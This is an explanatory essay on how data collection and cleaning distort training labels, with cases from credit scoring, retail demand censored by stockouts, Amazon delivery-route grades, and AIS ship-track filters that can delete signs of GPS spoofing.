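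A German bank received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. (These records are not the better-known German Credit dataset, which has its own coding errors.) A 2013 study applied a statistical correction for the missing outcomes. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), by one of the same researchers, reanalyses the records and concludes that they do not identify what the correction is supposed to correct for, so a better algorithm would not help. It also reports two mistakes in the original data preparation, neither of which affected the conclusions. Age was miscoded, and the categories of a duration variable differed between the accepted and rejected files.

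The same paper cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeatedly retraining a model with reject inference can raise its accuracy while its recall (sensitivity) falls sharply. When defaults are rare, a model can easily have high accuracy and low recall. If a model predicted that all 4,000 of the German bank's borrowers would repay, it would be about 96% accurate but identify no defaulters.

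Lenders could approve a random sample of applicants they would normally reject and see whether they repay. The FDIC manual says that lending to such people just to improve a model would cost too much and could do harm. The cost depends on how far below the usual cut-off the lender goes, and a small trial just below it would be the cheapest way to check whether the cut-off is set correctly.

Where few people have ever borrowed, researchers may have no suitable repayment data. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, tested a credit-scoring method on survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, using bank account ownership as the label. They chose this label because no public African dataset with default labels had the personal attributes they needed to check for unfairness. They argue that the trade-offs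 between accuracy, fairness and interpretability have the same structure as in default prediction. That may justify the label for comparing methods, but a lender that adopted it would favour people who resemble existing bank customers, whether or not they repay.

### Default or profit

A lender aims to make money, and avoiding defaults is only part of that. A model trained to predict defaults treats an unpaid $500 the same as an unpaid $20,000, and it doesn't account for how much a customer pays in interest and fees.

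Suppose one credit card customer pays the full balance on time every month. The bank earns $40 a year from the shops where the customer uses the card, with almost no risk of default. Another customer pays $270 a year, made up of $150 in interest and four late fees of $30, but has a 10% chance of defaulting and costing the bank $2,000. The expected loss is $200, which leaves an expected profit of $70. A model that predicts default ranks the punctual customer first, while one that predicts profit ranks the late payer first. Without the late fees, the bank would expect to lose $50 on the late payer, and both models would rank the punctual customer first.

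The FDIC manual describes a similar target called revenue scoring. These models rank new accounts by the revenue the bank can expect in the first 12 months, using predictors such as how much of their credit limit customers use and how much debt they carry from month to month. Revenue in this period differs from profit because interest and late fees start to arrive within weeks, while many defaults happen after the first year. A 12-month revenue label therefore includes much of what a struggling customer pays but little of what the bank later loses.

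Banks that use revenue scores alongside credit bureau scores can still reject an applicant who is expected to bring in high revenue but is too likely to default. A profit target may also help some borrowers, since a bank could accept people whom a strict default model would refuse. In either case, the bank has chosen the goal deliberately, and the regulator's manual describes it. Neither a default label nor a profit label measures whether the loan was good for the borrower, and a loan can score higher on a profit label because the borrower had difficulties.

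### Why lenders prefer simple, stable definitions

Gayler agrees with Hand that calling a customer a defaulter after three missed payments is somewhat arbitrary, and that four might work better in a different economy. He writes that many such choices in credit scoring have no obviously correct answer. Credit scorers therefore look for choices they can change slightly without much effect on the model. If moving the threshold from 90 to 120 days changed how the model ranked applicants, an experienced developer would distrust it, because it would depend on a choice with no clear justification.

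Another reason is that models age. The economy, the people who apply and the lender's computer systems can all change while a model built on records from three years ago is used for three more. Gayler says that credit scorers add much of their value by anticipating such changes, and that they accept a slightly worse fit to old data in return for a model that deteriorates slowly. A definition that rarely changes also lets lenders compare loans from different years. *The loss optimisation of loan recovery decision times using forecast cash flows* (2020) recommends a default definition that stays stable over time, with few accounts recovering after they meet it.

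These are good reasons to keep a threshold fixed, but they do not justify leaving out the middle group or the rejected applicants. A stable definition helps only if lenders keep recording missed payments in the same way.

### Loans that had to count as current

In March 2020, the US Congress passed the CARES Act, which included a rule on how lenders report accounts to credit bureaus, now in *§ 1681s–2* of the U.S. Code. If a lender let a borrower affected by the COVID-19 pandemic defer or reduce payments, and the borrower kept to the new terms, the lender had to report the account as current. An account that was already delinquent stayed delinquent until the borrower caught up, and the rule did not apply to loans the lender had already charged off. The rule covered arrangements made from 31 January 2020 until 120 days after the end of the national emergency.

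Student loans got broader relief. The federal government holds about 93% of them, and it automatically suspended payments on nearly all of these, according to FinRegLab (2023), a research organisation that studies financial technology. Section 3513 of the act, published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), required the government to report each suspended payment to the credit bureaus as if the borrower had made it.

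Marking paused student loans as "current" was accurate in the sense that borrowers missed no payment they owed during the pause. But their files looked the same whether they could easily have paid or could not have paid at all. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports the effect on borrowers who were behind on their student loans in 2019 but not in default. Their median credit score rose from 501 at the end of 2019 to 575 a year later because the pause marked their loans as current. In late 2022, another programme marked defaulted loans as current too.

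Student loan payments resumed in October 2023, but for the next year the government did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus. During this "on-ramp", it reset loans to current once they were more than 90 days late, so a training label of "ever 90 days late" would have missed these borrowers. The on-ramp ended in October 2024, and delinquencies began to reappear on credit files in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, the reported share of student loan balances at least 90 days late rose from below 1% to nearly 8%.

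The New York Fed had used delinquencies from 2016 to 2019 to estimate how far credit scores would fall. Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) reported the actual declines. The scores come from the credit bureau Equifax, and lenders usually consider borrowers who score below 620 subprime.

| Score before the delinquency | Expected average fall | Actual average fall | Newly delinquent borrowers |
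|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 87 | 74 | 3.2 million |
| 620 to 719 | 143 to 165 | 140 | 2.0 million |
| 720 and above | 165 to 171 | 177 | 0.4 million |

More than 2.2 million borrowers lost over 100 points from their credit scores, and more than a million of those lost at least 150. The fall did less harm to people who already had subprime scores, since most lenders would probably have refused them anyway. About 2.4 million borrowers had scores above 620 before the fall, and many of them would have qualified for a new car loan, mortgage or credit card.

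The older data predicted the falls in credit scores well, partly because the scoring formula responds to a reported delinquency in much the same way in any year. They were less useful for predicting who would fail to pay. A federal student loan defaults after 270 days of missed payments, so new defaults first appeared on credit files in the last quarter of 2025. *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) counted about 3.6 million by the end of March 2026. The borrowers' average score fell from 567 in the third quarter of 2024 to 476 at the end of 2025. Only about a quarter of them had been behind or in default in 2019, and nearly half had no student loan or no payment due that year.

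Lenders rarely publish how they treat records from 2020 to 2024, and each option has a drawback. A developer who keeps the records unchanged trains the model on borrowers who look reliable because nobody asked them to pay. Dropping those years removes the repayment history of people who first borrowed during the payment pause, and relying on records from before 2020 would miss many of the same people. Adding an input that marks paused loans lets the model distinguish them from other loans, but whether those borrowers would have repaid remains unknown.

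The New York Fed's economists combined the credit files, where they could, with the government's own records, which still included missed payments that the files left out. They estimated that 15.6% of student loan balances were more than 30 days late at the end of the on-ramp, even though the credit files showed hardly any delinquency. Lenders do not normally have access to such government records for individual applicants.

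The problem extends beyond student loans, because a car lender can define default entirely by its own customers' payments and still use a credit score as an input. In 2022, a score of 620 could belong to someone who had never missed a payment or to someone whose missed student loan payments would have appeared on file in another year. By Gayler's timetable, a model launched at the end of 2026 could be built using applications from late 2023, when the on-ramp was still keeping missed student loan payments off credit files.

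Records from 2025 and 2026 have the opposite problem, since they concentrate several years of postponed delinquencies in a short period. In the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student loan balances were at least 90 days late, according to Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, while the rate at which balances newly became seriously delinquent had fallen from 14.26% to 7.72%. More delinquencies may follow. About 7 million borrowers were enrolled in SAVE, a repayment plan that the government is ending after a court challenge. As of May 2026, very few of them had started paying again, so most had not yet had a chance to miss a payment.

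## Shop sales recorded as customer demand

A lender keeps a file on every applicant it rejects, but a shop usually has no record of the customers who found an empty shelf and left. To decide how much to order, the shop needs to know demand, the number of units customers would buy if the product never ran out. Its tills record only sales. Censored demand is the customer demand that sales records miss because the product had run out. In the earlier notation, the wanted outcome *Y* is demand, and the label is

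*Y′* = min(*Y*, *S*)

where *S* is the stock that day. On days when the product sells out, the label is simply the stock level.

### The loop between forecasts and orders

Suppose customers want 16 units of a product every day and the shop stocks 10. It sells 10 each day, so the model forecasts 10 and the shop orders 10 again. Testing the forecast against later sales shows no error, although the shop fails to meet more than a third of the demand.

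Orders stay at 10 because demand in this example never varies. Suppose instead that customers want 12 units on half the days and 20 on the other half, in no predictable order, so the average is still 16. The shop starts each day with 16 units, and every month it resets that number to its forecast, which is the previous month's average sales. In the first month it sells 12 on quiet days and 16 on busy ones, an average of 14. Stocking 14 the next month lowers average sales to 13, stocking 13 lowers them to 12.5, and the stock keeps falling towards 12, the demand on a quiet day. A large enough buffer reverses the fall. If the shop always stocks four units more than the forecast, its stock climbs towards 20 and the forecast towards the true average demand of 16.

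In *Censored Data Forecasting*, Pedregal and Trapero (2024) simulated a year of this process, using each day's forecast to set the next day's stock. Under a standard forecasting method, stock levels fell steadily after the first stockout. The method did better when the simulated shop aimed to run out less often, because its sales were then closer to demand. They concede that a real manager would notice the decline and override the forecast. *Tobit Exponential Smoothing* (2024) reports the same decline on a sales series from M5, a public retail dataset, when the shop aimed to have enough stock 70% of the time. M5 doesn't record stockouts, so that test used recorded sales as the "true" demand.

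### Empty shelves and zero sales

A product that is missing from the shelf all day has zero sales, just like a product nobody wants. A model trained to treat zero sales as zero demand will underestimate demand for the missing product.

*One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes three years of weekly sales for 599 store-product pairs, taken from the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, a forecasting and ordering contest. About 43% of the weekly records show zero sales, and 10.6% are marked as out of stock. All the marked weeks have zero sales, so roughly a quarter of the zeros come from weeks without stock. This also means the marks must miss any week in which a product sold a few units and then ran out.

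Researchers whose data don't mark stockouts have to guess when they happened. *A Nonparametric Framework for Online Stochastic Matching with Correlated Arrivals* (2022) uses orders from the Chinese retailer JD.com. In choosing the 40 best-selling products, the researchers dropped any product that had a day without sales, since it might have been out of stock, and assumed that the others had enough stock. That is a reasonable guess for best-sellers, but this rule would keep a product that sold out at noon every day. *InvEvolve* (2026) describes a benchmark that required a minimum volume of sales, partly to avoid mistaking products that often ran out for products with low demand. That requirement probably removes some of the products with the worst shortages.

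A better practice is to record why a figure is zero. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, separately labels true zeros, closed outlets, incomplete data feeds and stockouts. If someone fills in a missing value, the system keeps the original status alongside it.

### Forecasts before and after estimating lost sales

*FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that marks stockouts hour by hour. The data come from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer that delivers within about three kilometres of each of its stores. Each of the 50,000 series follows one perishable product at one store for 90 days in spring 2024. The series cover 898 stores in 18 cities and 863 products, or 865 according to Dingdong's web page for the dataset. Warehouse systems tracked stock every hour, so nobody had to infer stockouts from sales. According to the web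 page, about 20% of the data come from stockouts. Fewer than 2% of products are out of stock after the morning delivery at 6:00, but the share reaches 26% by 20:00, so evening demand is the most likely to be missing from the sales records.

The best-known public retail datasets do not mark stockouts. M5 and Favorita give daily sales, and an older Walmart dataset gives weekly sales. Stockouts are hard to infer from weekly totals, because losing one day's sales typically lowers the total by only about 10%. Wang and colleagues say that no earlier public dataset had verifiable stockout marks, but the replication data for Conlon and Mortimer's *Demand Estimation under Incomplete Product Availability* (2013) come from vending machines whose wireless system recorded availability every four hours.

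Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Dingdong, trained the same forecasting models on raw sales and on sales with the lost demand added back. They estimated the lost demand with TimesNet, a neural network that fills in the out-of-stock hours from sales at other times, discounts, weather and the calendar. The table gives one forecasting model's results for seven-day forecasts. Error is the sum of all the misses as a share of total sales, and a negative bias means the forecasts were too low overall.

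| Products | Error, raw sales | Error, lost demand added | Bias, raw sales | Bias, lost demand added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.75% | 29.02% | −7.37% | +2.58% |
| High sellers | 27.95% | 23.03% | −11.46% | +0.87% |
| Low sellers | 37.04% | 37.33% | −1.72% | +7.78% |

The correction removed a large underestimate for high sellers. For low sellers, it left the error about the same and made the forecasts too high, which for fresh food means waste. Another method of filling in the gaps left a bias of only 0.17% for low sellers, so the choice of method caused part of the problem.

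These tests cover only periods when the product was in stock, since nobody knows the demand at other times. Busy days are more likely to end in a stockout, so a model trained on raw sales may underestimate demand by even more on the days the tests leave out.

Wang and colleagues also tested the estimates of lost demand directly by hiding some sales from hours when the product was in stock, in patterns that imitated real stockouts, and having each method estimate them. TimesNet's total was 1.43% too high, while that of another method, SAITS, was 59.74% too low. A company that chose SAITS would have restored only about 40% of the lost demand to its data and might have thought the problem was solved.

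Other researchers have since treated such estimates as true demand. *Contextual Decision Making* (2026) compares ordering methods on a related Dingdong dataset with 576 products and 1,057 stores. It uses the TimesNet procedure to estimate demand during stockouts, then uses the completed data for both training and testing. If TimesNet underestimates demand for a product, an ordering method that makes the same mistake will score well.

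### What each remedy assumes

One remedy is masking, which treats stockout periods as missing data instead of low sales. Szabłowski's winning entry in the VN2 competition used masking and had total costs 13.2% below the organisers' benchmark. The entry had many other features, though, and Szabłowski's report does not isolate the effect of masking. Because masking excludes stockout periods, it assumes that average demand was the same whether or not the product was in stock.

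That assumption fails if busy days cause the stockouts. In the example with demand of 12 or 20, a shop that stocks 14 units sells out on every busy day, and its average sales are 13. If an analyst masks the stockout days, only the quiet days remain and the average falls to 12, further from the true average demand of 16. Masking then makes the forecast worse unless the model has other information that distinguishes busy days from quiet ones.

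Estimating the missing sales keeps sold-out days in the data. The simplest method uses the shop's usual pattern of sales through the day. If a shop sells 100 boxes of strawberries before running out at 11:00, and normally makes half its sales by then, the estimate for the day is 200. This assumes that customers came at their usual times, so 200 is too high if a morning promotion brought them in early. Pedregal and Trapero's method, named after the economist James Tobin, treats a sellout as evidence that demand was at least as high as the stock, and estimates how much higher from the shape of the demand distribution. It assumes that random variation follows a bell curve and that the recorded stock level is right. In their simulation, its accuracy hardly depended on how often the shop ran out.

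Both methods usually treat each product separately, but customers may switch between products. When one brand of milk sells out, some people buy another, so the second brand's sales overstate its own demand. Adding back the first brand's lost sales without correcting the second brand's counts those customers twice. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (2026) covers sales records that don't show when each product ran out, so the analyst doesn't know which products later customers could choose from. *Bayesian Inference of Arrival Rate and Substitution Behavior from Sales Transaction Data* (2015) studied a bakery's cookies over 151 periods and found that customers were generally unwilling to switch. It estimated that the bakery lost 1,535 sales of chocolate chip cookies alone because of stockouts.

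Sometimes sales records are not enough to determine how much to order. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) considers a manager who stocks more when a forecast, which nobody saved, predicts a busy day. Days with plenty of stock are then unrepresentative. In the paper's example, daily demand is either one unit or none. The records show no demand on 20% of days and demand for one unit on another 20%, and the shelf was empty on the other 60%. If the odds of no demand on the empty-shelf days could be up to 11 times higher or lower than on the other days, the true share of days without demand could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. With the costs the paper assumes, ordering is the better choice at one end of that range and not ordering is better at the other. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range, but stocking the shelf on some of the days when it would otherwise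 be empty would.

### When sales spikes are deleted as outliers

Stockouts keep some high demand out of the sales record, and data cleaning can delete the high-demand days that were recorded. Suppose a shop has 97 ordinary days with average sales of 16 units and a standard deviation of 4, and three promotion days on which it sold 50 units each. Over all 100 days, the mean is 17.0 and the standard deviation is 7.0, so the three-standard-deviation rule that deleted the van breakdowns would also delete all three promotions, because they are above 38. If the shop uses the cleaned average to stock 20 units for the next promotion, it will sell 20, and promotions will appear to barely raise sales in the new record.

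Promotions are too common and predictable to treat as errors. In Dingdong's data, promotions raised sales by a median factor of 1.43, and deeper discounts were associated with more stockouts. Recording the promotion as an input lets a model learn its effect without raising the forecast for other days.

*Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes waves of panic buying in March and November 2020, which emptied shelves of hand sanitiser and masks, then toilet paper, baking supplies and long-life food. Sales during these waves were unusually high but still understated demand, because stock ran out. Forecasters have a good reason to remove these sales from the data. Models often use sales from the same week a year earlier, so the March 2020 surge, if left unmarked, would have inflated forecasts for March 2021.

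As with the breakdowns, deleting a spike is right if it is an error or if the forecast is for an ordinary week, but wrong if the same forecast sets the emergency stock. *In Defense of Outliers* (2010), a blog post from the software company SAS, accepts that adjusting outliers can produce a better model but warns that ignoring them leads to "excessive (and unjustified) confidence". An analyst can leave a spike out of the average and still use it to estimate how widely demand could vary.

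Forecasters can also keep data from the pandemic without letting it dominate. In *Forecasting interrupted time series*, Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar compare several methods, including marking the period as missing, modelling the interruption as a separate event and giving its records less weight. Adulyasak and colleagues suggest dividing the history into the time before the pandemic, the panic-buying waves and the steady period afterwards, then testing different mixtures of the three. They point out that some habits never changed. For example, people who buy pasta still tend to buy sauce.

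*The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021), a study of retail in Austria, reports that it left 2020 data out of one forecast to estimate sales without the pandemic, and planned another that included the pandemic's effects. It kept the Black Friday peaks and flagged them.

Sales surges deleted during data cleaning can also be useful data. Adulyasak and colleagues describe a system that detects early signs of panic buying in sales data, so that a retailer can limit purchases per customer while it still has stock. They cite a study of a North American grocery chain, using sales records through the first wave of COVID-19, in which such a tool could have raised access to essential products by about 57%. The researchers needed records of a real surge to test whether the tool worked.

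### Who goes without

When a shop orders too little, it loses sales and some customers go without the product. The VN2 contest charged 1.0 for each unit of unmet demand and 0.2 per week for each unsold unit, whatever the product. Those costs encourage a retailer to stock generously, but they don't measure how badly a customer needed the item. Adulyasak and colleagues argue that empty shelves hurt vulnerable people and those with limited mobility most, because they depend on local stores, but offer no measurements.

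There is little direct evidence that forecasting models trained on censored records have left people without food or medicine. Evidence from public health systems mostly concerns the older, manual version of the loop. In *Procurement process and shortages of essential medicines in public health facilities*, a health assistant in Nepal says that patients sometimes want more medicine than the year before, but the health post cannot supply it and its authorised stock level then goes down. An Ethiopian official interviewed for *Obstetric Emergency Supply Chain Dynamics and Information Flow* says that national planners use stock issued in place of actual consumption, which could make their estimates too high or too low.

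Health supply systems are starting to use machine learning. Sierra Leone allocated medicines mainly by a three-month rolling average of demand, and on average 40% of each facility's records were missing or unreliable, according to *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (2022). *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) presents a model that predicts demand from monthly consumption, the only digitised data available for the purpose, and pools records across facilities to make up for scarce data. The paper also cites a World Health Organization assessment of several African countries, including Sierra Leone, which found that health facilities had less than 40% of essential maternal medicines readily available. If most facilities run out of the same medicine, the pooled records will also understate the need for it unless someone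 corrects them for stockouts.

*Rapid diagnostic test supply chain and consumption study in Cabo Delgado, Mozambique* attempted to correct malaria test consumption data for stockouts. The researchers took consumption during periods of full stock as the true rate and applied it to the days when a health centre might have run out. They could not always tell which days those were, so they reported a range of estimates for the unmet need.

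## Delivery routes graded by the company, and vessel tracks cleaned of odd positions

A delivery company's route plans shape its records of where drivers went. Amazon released such records in 2021 for a contest, the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, where teams predicted the order in which a driver would visit a day's stops. Amazon had graded each route, so the data include its view of a good route. Ship-tracking records have no such grades, and the main decision in cleaning them is which positions to delete. The usual rules delete the kind of movement that false satellite signals produce.

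### How Amazon graded its routes

*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Contestants trained their methods on 6,112 of them, and the organisers kept the other 3,072 for scoring. The average training route had 148 stops and took about eight hours.

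Amazon graded 2,718 of the training routes high, 3,292 medium and 102 low. The winning team, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), wrote in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* that Amazon did so "for undisclosed reasons". Merchán and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, later wrote that the grades reflect delivery defects and other measures that fall broadly under driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. They gave no weights or formula, so an outsider cannot check why a route got its grade.

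All the routes used for scoring were graded high. According to Cook and colleagues, the final scoring also left out routes on which a driver had to return to a stop after failing to deliver a package. Applied to the training routes, that condition would exclude 1,611 of the 2,718 graded high (59%). Good drivers routinely have failed deliveries, but a method could win the contest without handling them.

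### What the winning methods learned

The organisers compared each proposed route *B* with the driver's actual route *A*:

score = SD(*A*, *B*) × ERP(*A*, *B*) / *n*

SD measures how far the stops are out of order. ERP adds up the travel times between mismatched stops, and *n* is the number of changes needed to turn one route into the other. Swapping two neighbouring houses therefore raises the score only a little, while visiting the wrong side of town first raises it a lot. A perfect match scores 0.

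Cook and colleagues tried several kinds of route on the 1,107 high-graded training routes without return visits. A zone is a small planning area drawn up by Amazon, and a typical route makes about seven stops in each one.

| Proposed route | Average score |
|---|---|
| Stops in random order | 0.915 |
| Shortest route | 0.070 |
| Short route that finishes each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
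| The team's final method | 0.020 |
| Short route that follows the driver's own order of zones | 0.005 |

By estimated travel time, the drivers' routes were 12.9% longer than the shortest ones, so the contest penalised teams for finding faster routes. Amazon did this because it wanted software that would propose routes drivers were happy to follow. Drivers often changed the computed routes it already gave them, because they knew about traffic, parking and which stops to combine.

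The winning method used no neural network and trained in 109 seconds of the 12 hours allowed. For each new route, it found the most similar past route from the same depot and copied its order of zones. In this choice, it gave high-graded routes twice the weight of low-graded ones. It also used patterns in Amazon's zone codes, such as drivers' tendency to visit zones 1, 2 and 3 of one group and then 3, 2 and 1 of the next. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023), by the second-placed team, reports that even a route with the stops shuffled inside each zone scored about 0.02 if the zones were in the right order.

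Cook and colleagues could not tell whether they had learned drivers' habits or Amazon's planning process. The regular order of the zone codes may come from the software that proposed the routes, with drivers making only local changes. Separating the two would require the proposed routes, which Amazon did not release. The contest's stated aim was to capture what experienced drivers know, but the label was the route they drove, which mixes their knowledge with the company's plan.

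The grades seem to have mattered less than the number of routes. In *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences*, Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues (2022) trained a method on high-graded routes alone and then on all three grades. Adding the lower grades improved its score for predicting the order of zones from 0.0317 to 0.0289 (lower is better), which they attributed to the extra data. However, more than half of their test routes were graded medium or low, so the test measured how well the method copied drivers in general. A method that copied only the best drivers might have scored worse.

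### What the grades and data leave out

Apart from identifiers, the data list each route's depot, date, departure time, van capacity, stops, order of visits and grade. Each stop has an approximate location, a zone and average travel times to the other stops. Each package has a size, an expected handling time, a delivery status and sometimes a time window. The data do not record crashes, injuries, speeding or fatigue, and researchers cannot work out a driver's speed without arrival times at each stop, which are also missing.

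Merchán and colleagues wanted routes that a typical driver would consider good, and they expected drivers to weigh safety along with convenience and efficiency. That is plausible, since an experienced driver may avoid a dangerous turn or a bad place to park. But productivity also counts towards the grade, and a driver can gain time by speeding or skipping breaks. A model that proposes only the order of stops cannot copy the speeding, although it could copy an order that only a hurried driver can finish on time. Amazon may have considered safety under "driver experience", but the published account doesn't mention it there.

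Even punctuality had little influence on the contest. The drivers missed the time window at 647 of 163,177 stops, and when Cook and colleagues made their method respect the windows, its score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215.

Amazon may have accident records that it did not publish, so the missing fields are not evidence that its planners ignore safety. But nobody can use this dataset to find out whether high-graded routes are safer than the others.

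### LaDe, a dataset without grades

Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023) released *LaDe*, a much larger dataset from Cainiao, a Chinese logistics company. It covers 10.7 million packages that 21,000 couriers picked up or delivered over six months. *LaDe* gives each package's location and time requirements, along with the time and the courier's position at events such as accepting a task. The pickup records also include details of the courier and the surrounding area.

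Researchers use these records for several prediction targets. *PAPN* (2025) predicts a courier's pickup route. *ORBITER* (2026) chooses the next stop and is scored on whether the courier's actual next stop was its first choice or among its first three. *Integrated Order Dispatching and Routing for Last-Mile Pickup via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also decides which courier should take an order, and notes that couriers differ noticeably in efficiency. A model that predicts the next stop ignores such differences unless its developer adds them, because whatever the courier did counts as the right answer.

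According to *PAPN*, Wu and colleagues also released the code that turns the raw records into sequences or graphs for training. Outsiders can therefore check this step, unlike Amazon's grading, but they cannot tell from the code what Cainiao removed before the release. Each later project also chooses which records to use. *ORBITER*, for example, uses four cities and leaves out Hangzhou, which has the most records.

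A researcher could use the event times in LaDe to estimate how long a courier had been working or how fast the courier had travelled between tasks, as rough proxies for fatigue and speeding. The listed fields include no accident records to check these proxies against.

### Speed limits for ship records

Ships over 300 gross tons and all passenger ships must carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS). It broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and course at intervals of two seconds to three minutes. The position comes from the ship's own satellite navigation receiver. The records contain many errors, some caused by ships sharing an identity number, so researchers usually begin by deleting movements they think no ship could make.

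Their limits vary with the purpose. *AIS-LLM* (2025) trains a model to predict tracks, detect anomalies and assess collision risk. *STCAD* (2026) also detects anomalies, and *TempTPI* (2026) predicts a ship's next 30 minutes. *Predicting Barge Presence and Quantity on Inland Waterways using Vessel Tracking Data* (2025) estimates how many barges a vessel is moving. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) maps traffic, as does *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025), which covers the Baltic. In the table, "reported" speed is the speed given in the ship's message, and "computed" speed is the distance between the positions in two messages divided by the time between them.

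| Pipeline | Deletes speeds above | Also deletes |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting Barge Presence and Quantity on Inland Waterways using Vessel Tracking Data* | 25 knots reported | Speeds below 1 knot; ships at anchor or "not under command" |
| *AIS-LLM* | 30 knots reported | Short tracks; in Danish data, positions within a nautical mile of the shore |
| *STCAD* | 30 knots reported, 40 computed | Positions outside the Danish region |
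| *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* | 50 knots computed | Accelerations above 1 m/s² |
| *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* | 50 knots computed | Accelerations above 1 m/s² |
| *TempTPI* | 54 knots computed | Steps over 50 km; speeds below about 3 knots |

Unlike the three-standard-deviation rule, these limits are fixed in advance, so a large number of bad positions cannot shift them. But they depend on which ships the researchers had in mind. The hydrofoil ferries in Tokyo Bay reach 43 knots, and the first three pipelines in the table would delete their positions at that speed. AIS also reports a speed of 102.3 knots when the speed is unavailable, much as the pneumonia data used a heart rate of zero to mean "not measured". The barge pipeline makes an exception for this code. Without that exception, a pipeline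 that deletes everything above 30 knots would lose positions that may be correct.

A ship "not under command" cannot manoeuvre as the rules of navigation require. The barge researchers removed such ships because their movements are not typical. This is reasonable for counting barges but would be a serious mistake in a model of collision risk. *AIS-LLM*, which does assess collision risk, leaves out Danish waters close to the shore, where ships have the least room to turn and the water is shallowest.

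### Why the deleted jumps matter

Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, so the receiver loses its position and the ship's record has gaps. Spoofing replaces the real signals with counterfeit ones, so the receiver computes a false position and the AIS transmitter broadcasts it. The ship then seems to jump many kilometres in a minute, sail across land or travel in perfect circles. Filters that remove short tracks or tracks with gaps can therefore delete the signs of jamming, and filters that remove implausible speeds and distances delete the signs of spoofing.

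A speed filter can also delete the jumps that would expose false positions, while keeping some of the false positions themselves. Suppose a ship sends its position every minute, and a false signal places it 20 km away for an hour. (The numbers are invented, and I ignore the ship's own movement.) The filter deletes any message that implies a speed above 50 knots since the last message it kept. One minute after the jump, the implied speed is about 650 knots, so the filter deletes the message. By the thirteenth minute, the implied speed has fallen to just under 50 knots, so the filter accepts the false position and all those after it. When the interference stops, the filter deletes the first 12 true positions for the same reason. It has kept 48 of the 60 false positions.

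Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, compared each reported ship position with the one they expected from the ship's earlier speed and heading. In the raw data, 1.5% of positions were more than 5 km off. Removing positions on land and speeds above 60 knots reduced that share to 0.3%.

Most of those deviations were probably ordinary errors. More than a third of ships (36.1%) had at least one, but fewer than 1% had a sustained episode of implausible movement. Someone who deletes a jump without investigating it will usually be removing an error.

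### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Raymaker and colleagues studied AIS records of more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They found 17,936 episodes of implausible movement on 2,663 ships, lasting 31,328 hours in total. The episodes clustered in 31 areas, and 22 of these showed strong evidence of spoofing. Outside reports of spoofing or conflict supported 13 of the 22, including areas in the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz.

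In January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach reported GPS interference, according to *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026). By November, jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was targeting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

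The best-known accident is the grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* near Jeddah in May 2025, which immobilised it for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues attribute it to spoofing. In their data from January, the recorded positions of at least a dozen ships in the area jump onto a false straight line at the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, as the *MSC Antonia*'s false track. This is strong evidence that the interference was present months earlier, but weaker evidence of what caused the grounding, for which they cite trade publications and insurance firms. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) also links spoofing to collisions and fires, but RNTF is a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. None of these accounts is an official accident investigation.

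### Flagging records instead of deleting them

Researchers have good reason to delete odd positions, because uncleaned tracks are unusable for many purposes. A model that predicts routes would learn nothing useful from a track that shows a ship crossing an airport at 600 knots. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) matches ships' AIS tracks to artificial radio detections generated from those same tracks, so a doubtful track would make the correct match doubtful too. It therefore removes implausible movements and gaps, whether the cause is bad data or a "dark vessel", one that has stopped transmitting. This makes the experiment cleaner, but the results apply only to ships that behave normally.

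Raymaker and colleagues instead keep the odd positions and mark them. Their method flags a position if it is on land, implies a speed of more than 60 knots or is more than 5 km from where the ship should be. An episode begins when at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window are flagged, and ends after two hours without a flagged position. The method then looks for other ships with episodes at the same place and time. A filter that examines each ship separately cannot distinguish a faulty transmitter, which affects one ship, from a spoofing transmitter, which shifts the reported positions of many at once.

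In a check for false alarms at 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported spoofing, the method flagged a median of less than 0.1% of ships, and never more than 1%. Changing the 5 km threshold to anything from 2 to 10 km left all 31 areas in place.

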